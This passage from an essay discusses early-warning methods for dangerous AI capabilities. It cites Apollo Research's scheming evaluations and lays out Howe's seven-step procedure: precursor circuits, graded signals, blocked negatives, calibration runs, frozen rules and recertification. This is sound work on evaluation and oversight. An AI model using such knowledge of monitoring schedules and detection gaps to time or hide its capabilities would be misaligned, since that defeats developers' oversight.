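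Apollo Research recommends measuring the capability directly wherever possible. It also considers false alarms less critical than misses, which is reasonable when a miss could mean releasing a dangerous model. A direct test can't warn of a capability before it appears, but easier versions of the test might. Models generally scored higher on Apollo Research's scheming tests when they had more help, so a model in training may well pass a test with hints before it can pass without them. The study did not test whether the time between the two would be long enough to be useful.

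### Howe's recipe

Howe proposes a procedure that a laboratory could begin using immediately for a named capability. Each step has some support from small models, but several become much harder with a large one:

1. Identify the precursor circuit. This is possible for induction, but Apollo Research's experience suggests that a plausible guess won't do for more complex capabilities. The laboratory would first have to show that the precursor comes before the capability in runs where the capability does appear.

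2. Raise an alarm only when the precursor and an early, graded sign of the behaviour appear together. The graded sign requires a test on which models improve gradually. Apollo Research's hard tests would not work, because a score that stays at zero until a sudden success gives no early trace. Versions with hints are more promising.

3. Record both signals often. In Howe's runs the alarm typically came at 84% of the time to the event. If the same held for a capability that appeared on day 60 of training, the alarm would come on about day 50. Weekly checks would probably catch it in time, but monthly checks might not. The laboratory also has to check the negatives on the same schedule.

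4. Manufacture blocked negatives, including traps in which the precursor is useful for another reason. This is the most expensive step for initial training, for the reasons above. The safe-answer control suggests that traps are practical in fine-tuning, because a harmless dataset can cause large drift without any special design.

5. Train a set of unblocked runs with different random starting points and use them to calibrate the forecast. Howe advises laboratories to measure their own forecast interval, because the 84% figure may vary with the architecture or the capability. For a dangerous capability, this step means deliberately producing it several times, which would itself need strict precautions.

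6. Freeze the rule before using it. This costs almost nothing and would have removed any doubt about the choice of random forest over gradient boosting. An outside body could hold the frozen rule, which would be stronger evidence than a record in the laboratory's own files.

7. Monitor the real run, then certify the rule again after any change that could alter the pace of training. As the failures on Qwen 14B and under full training showed, this takes fresh positive runs as well as fresh negatives. Laboratories tend to change the model, the data and the training method with every generation, so a certificate earned on one frontier model would often be out of date by the time training began on the next.
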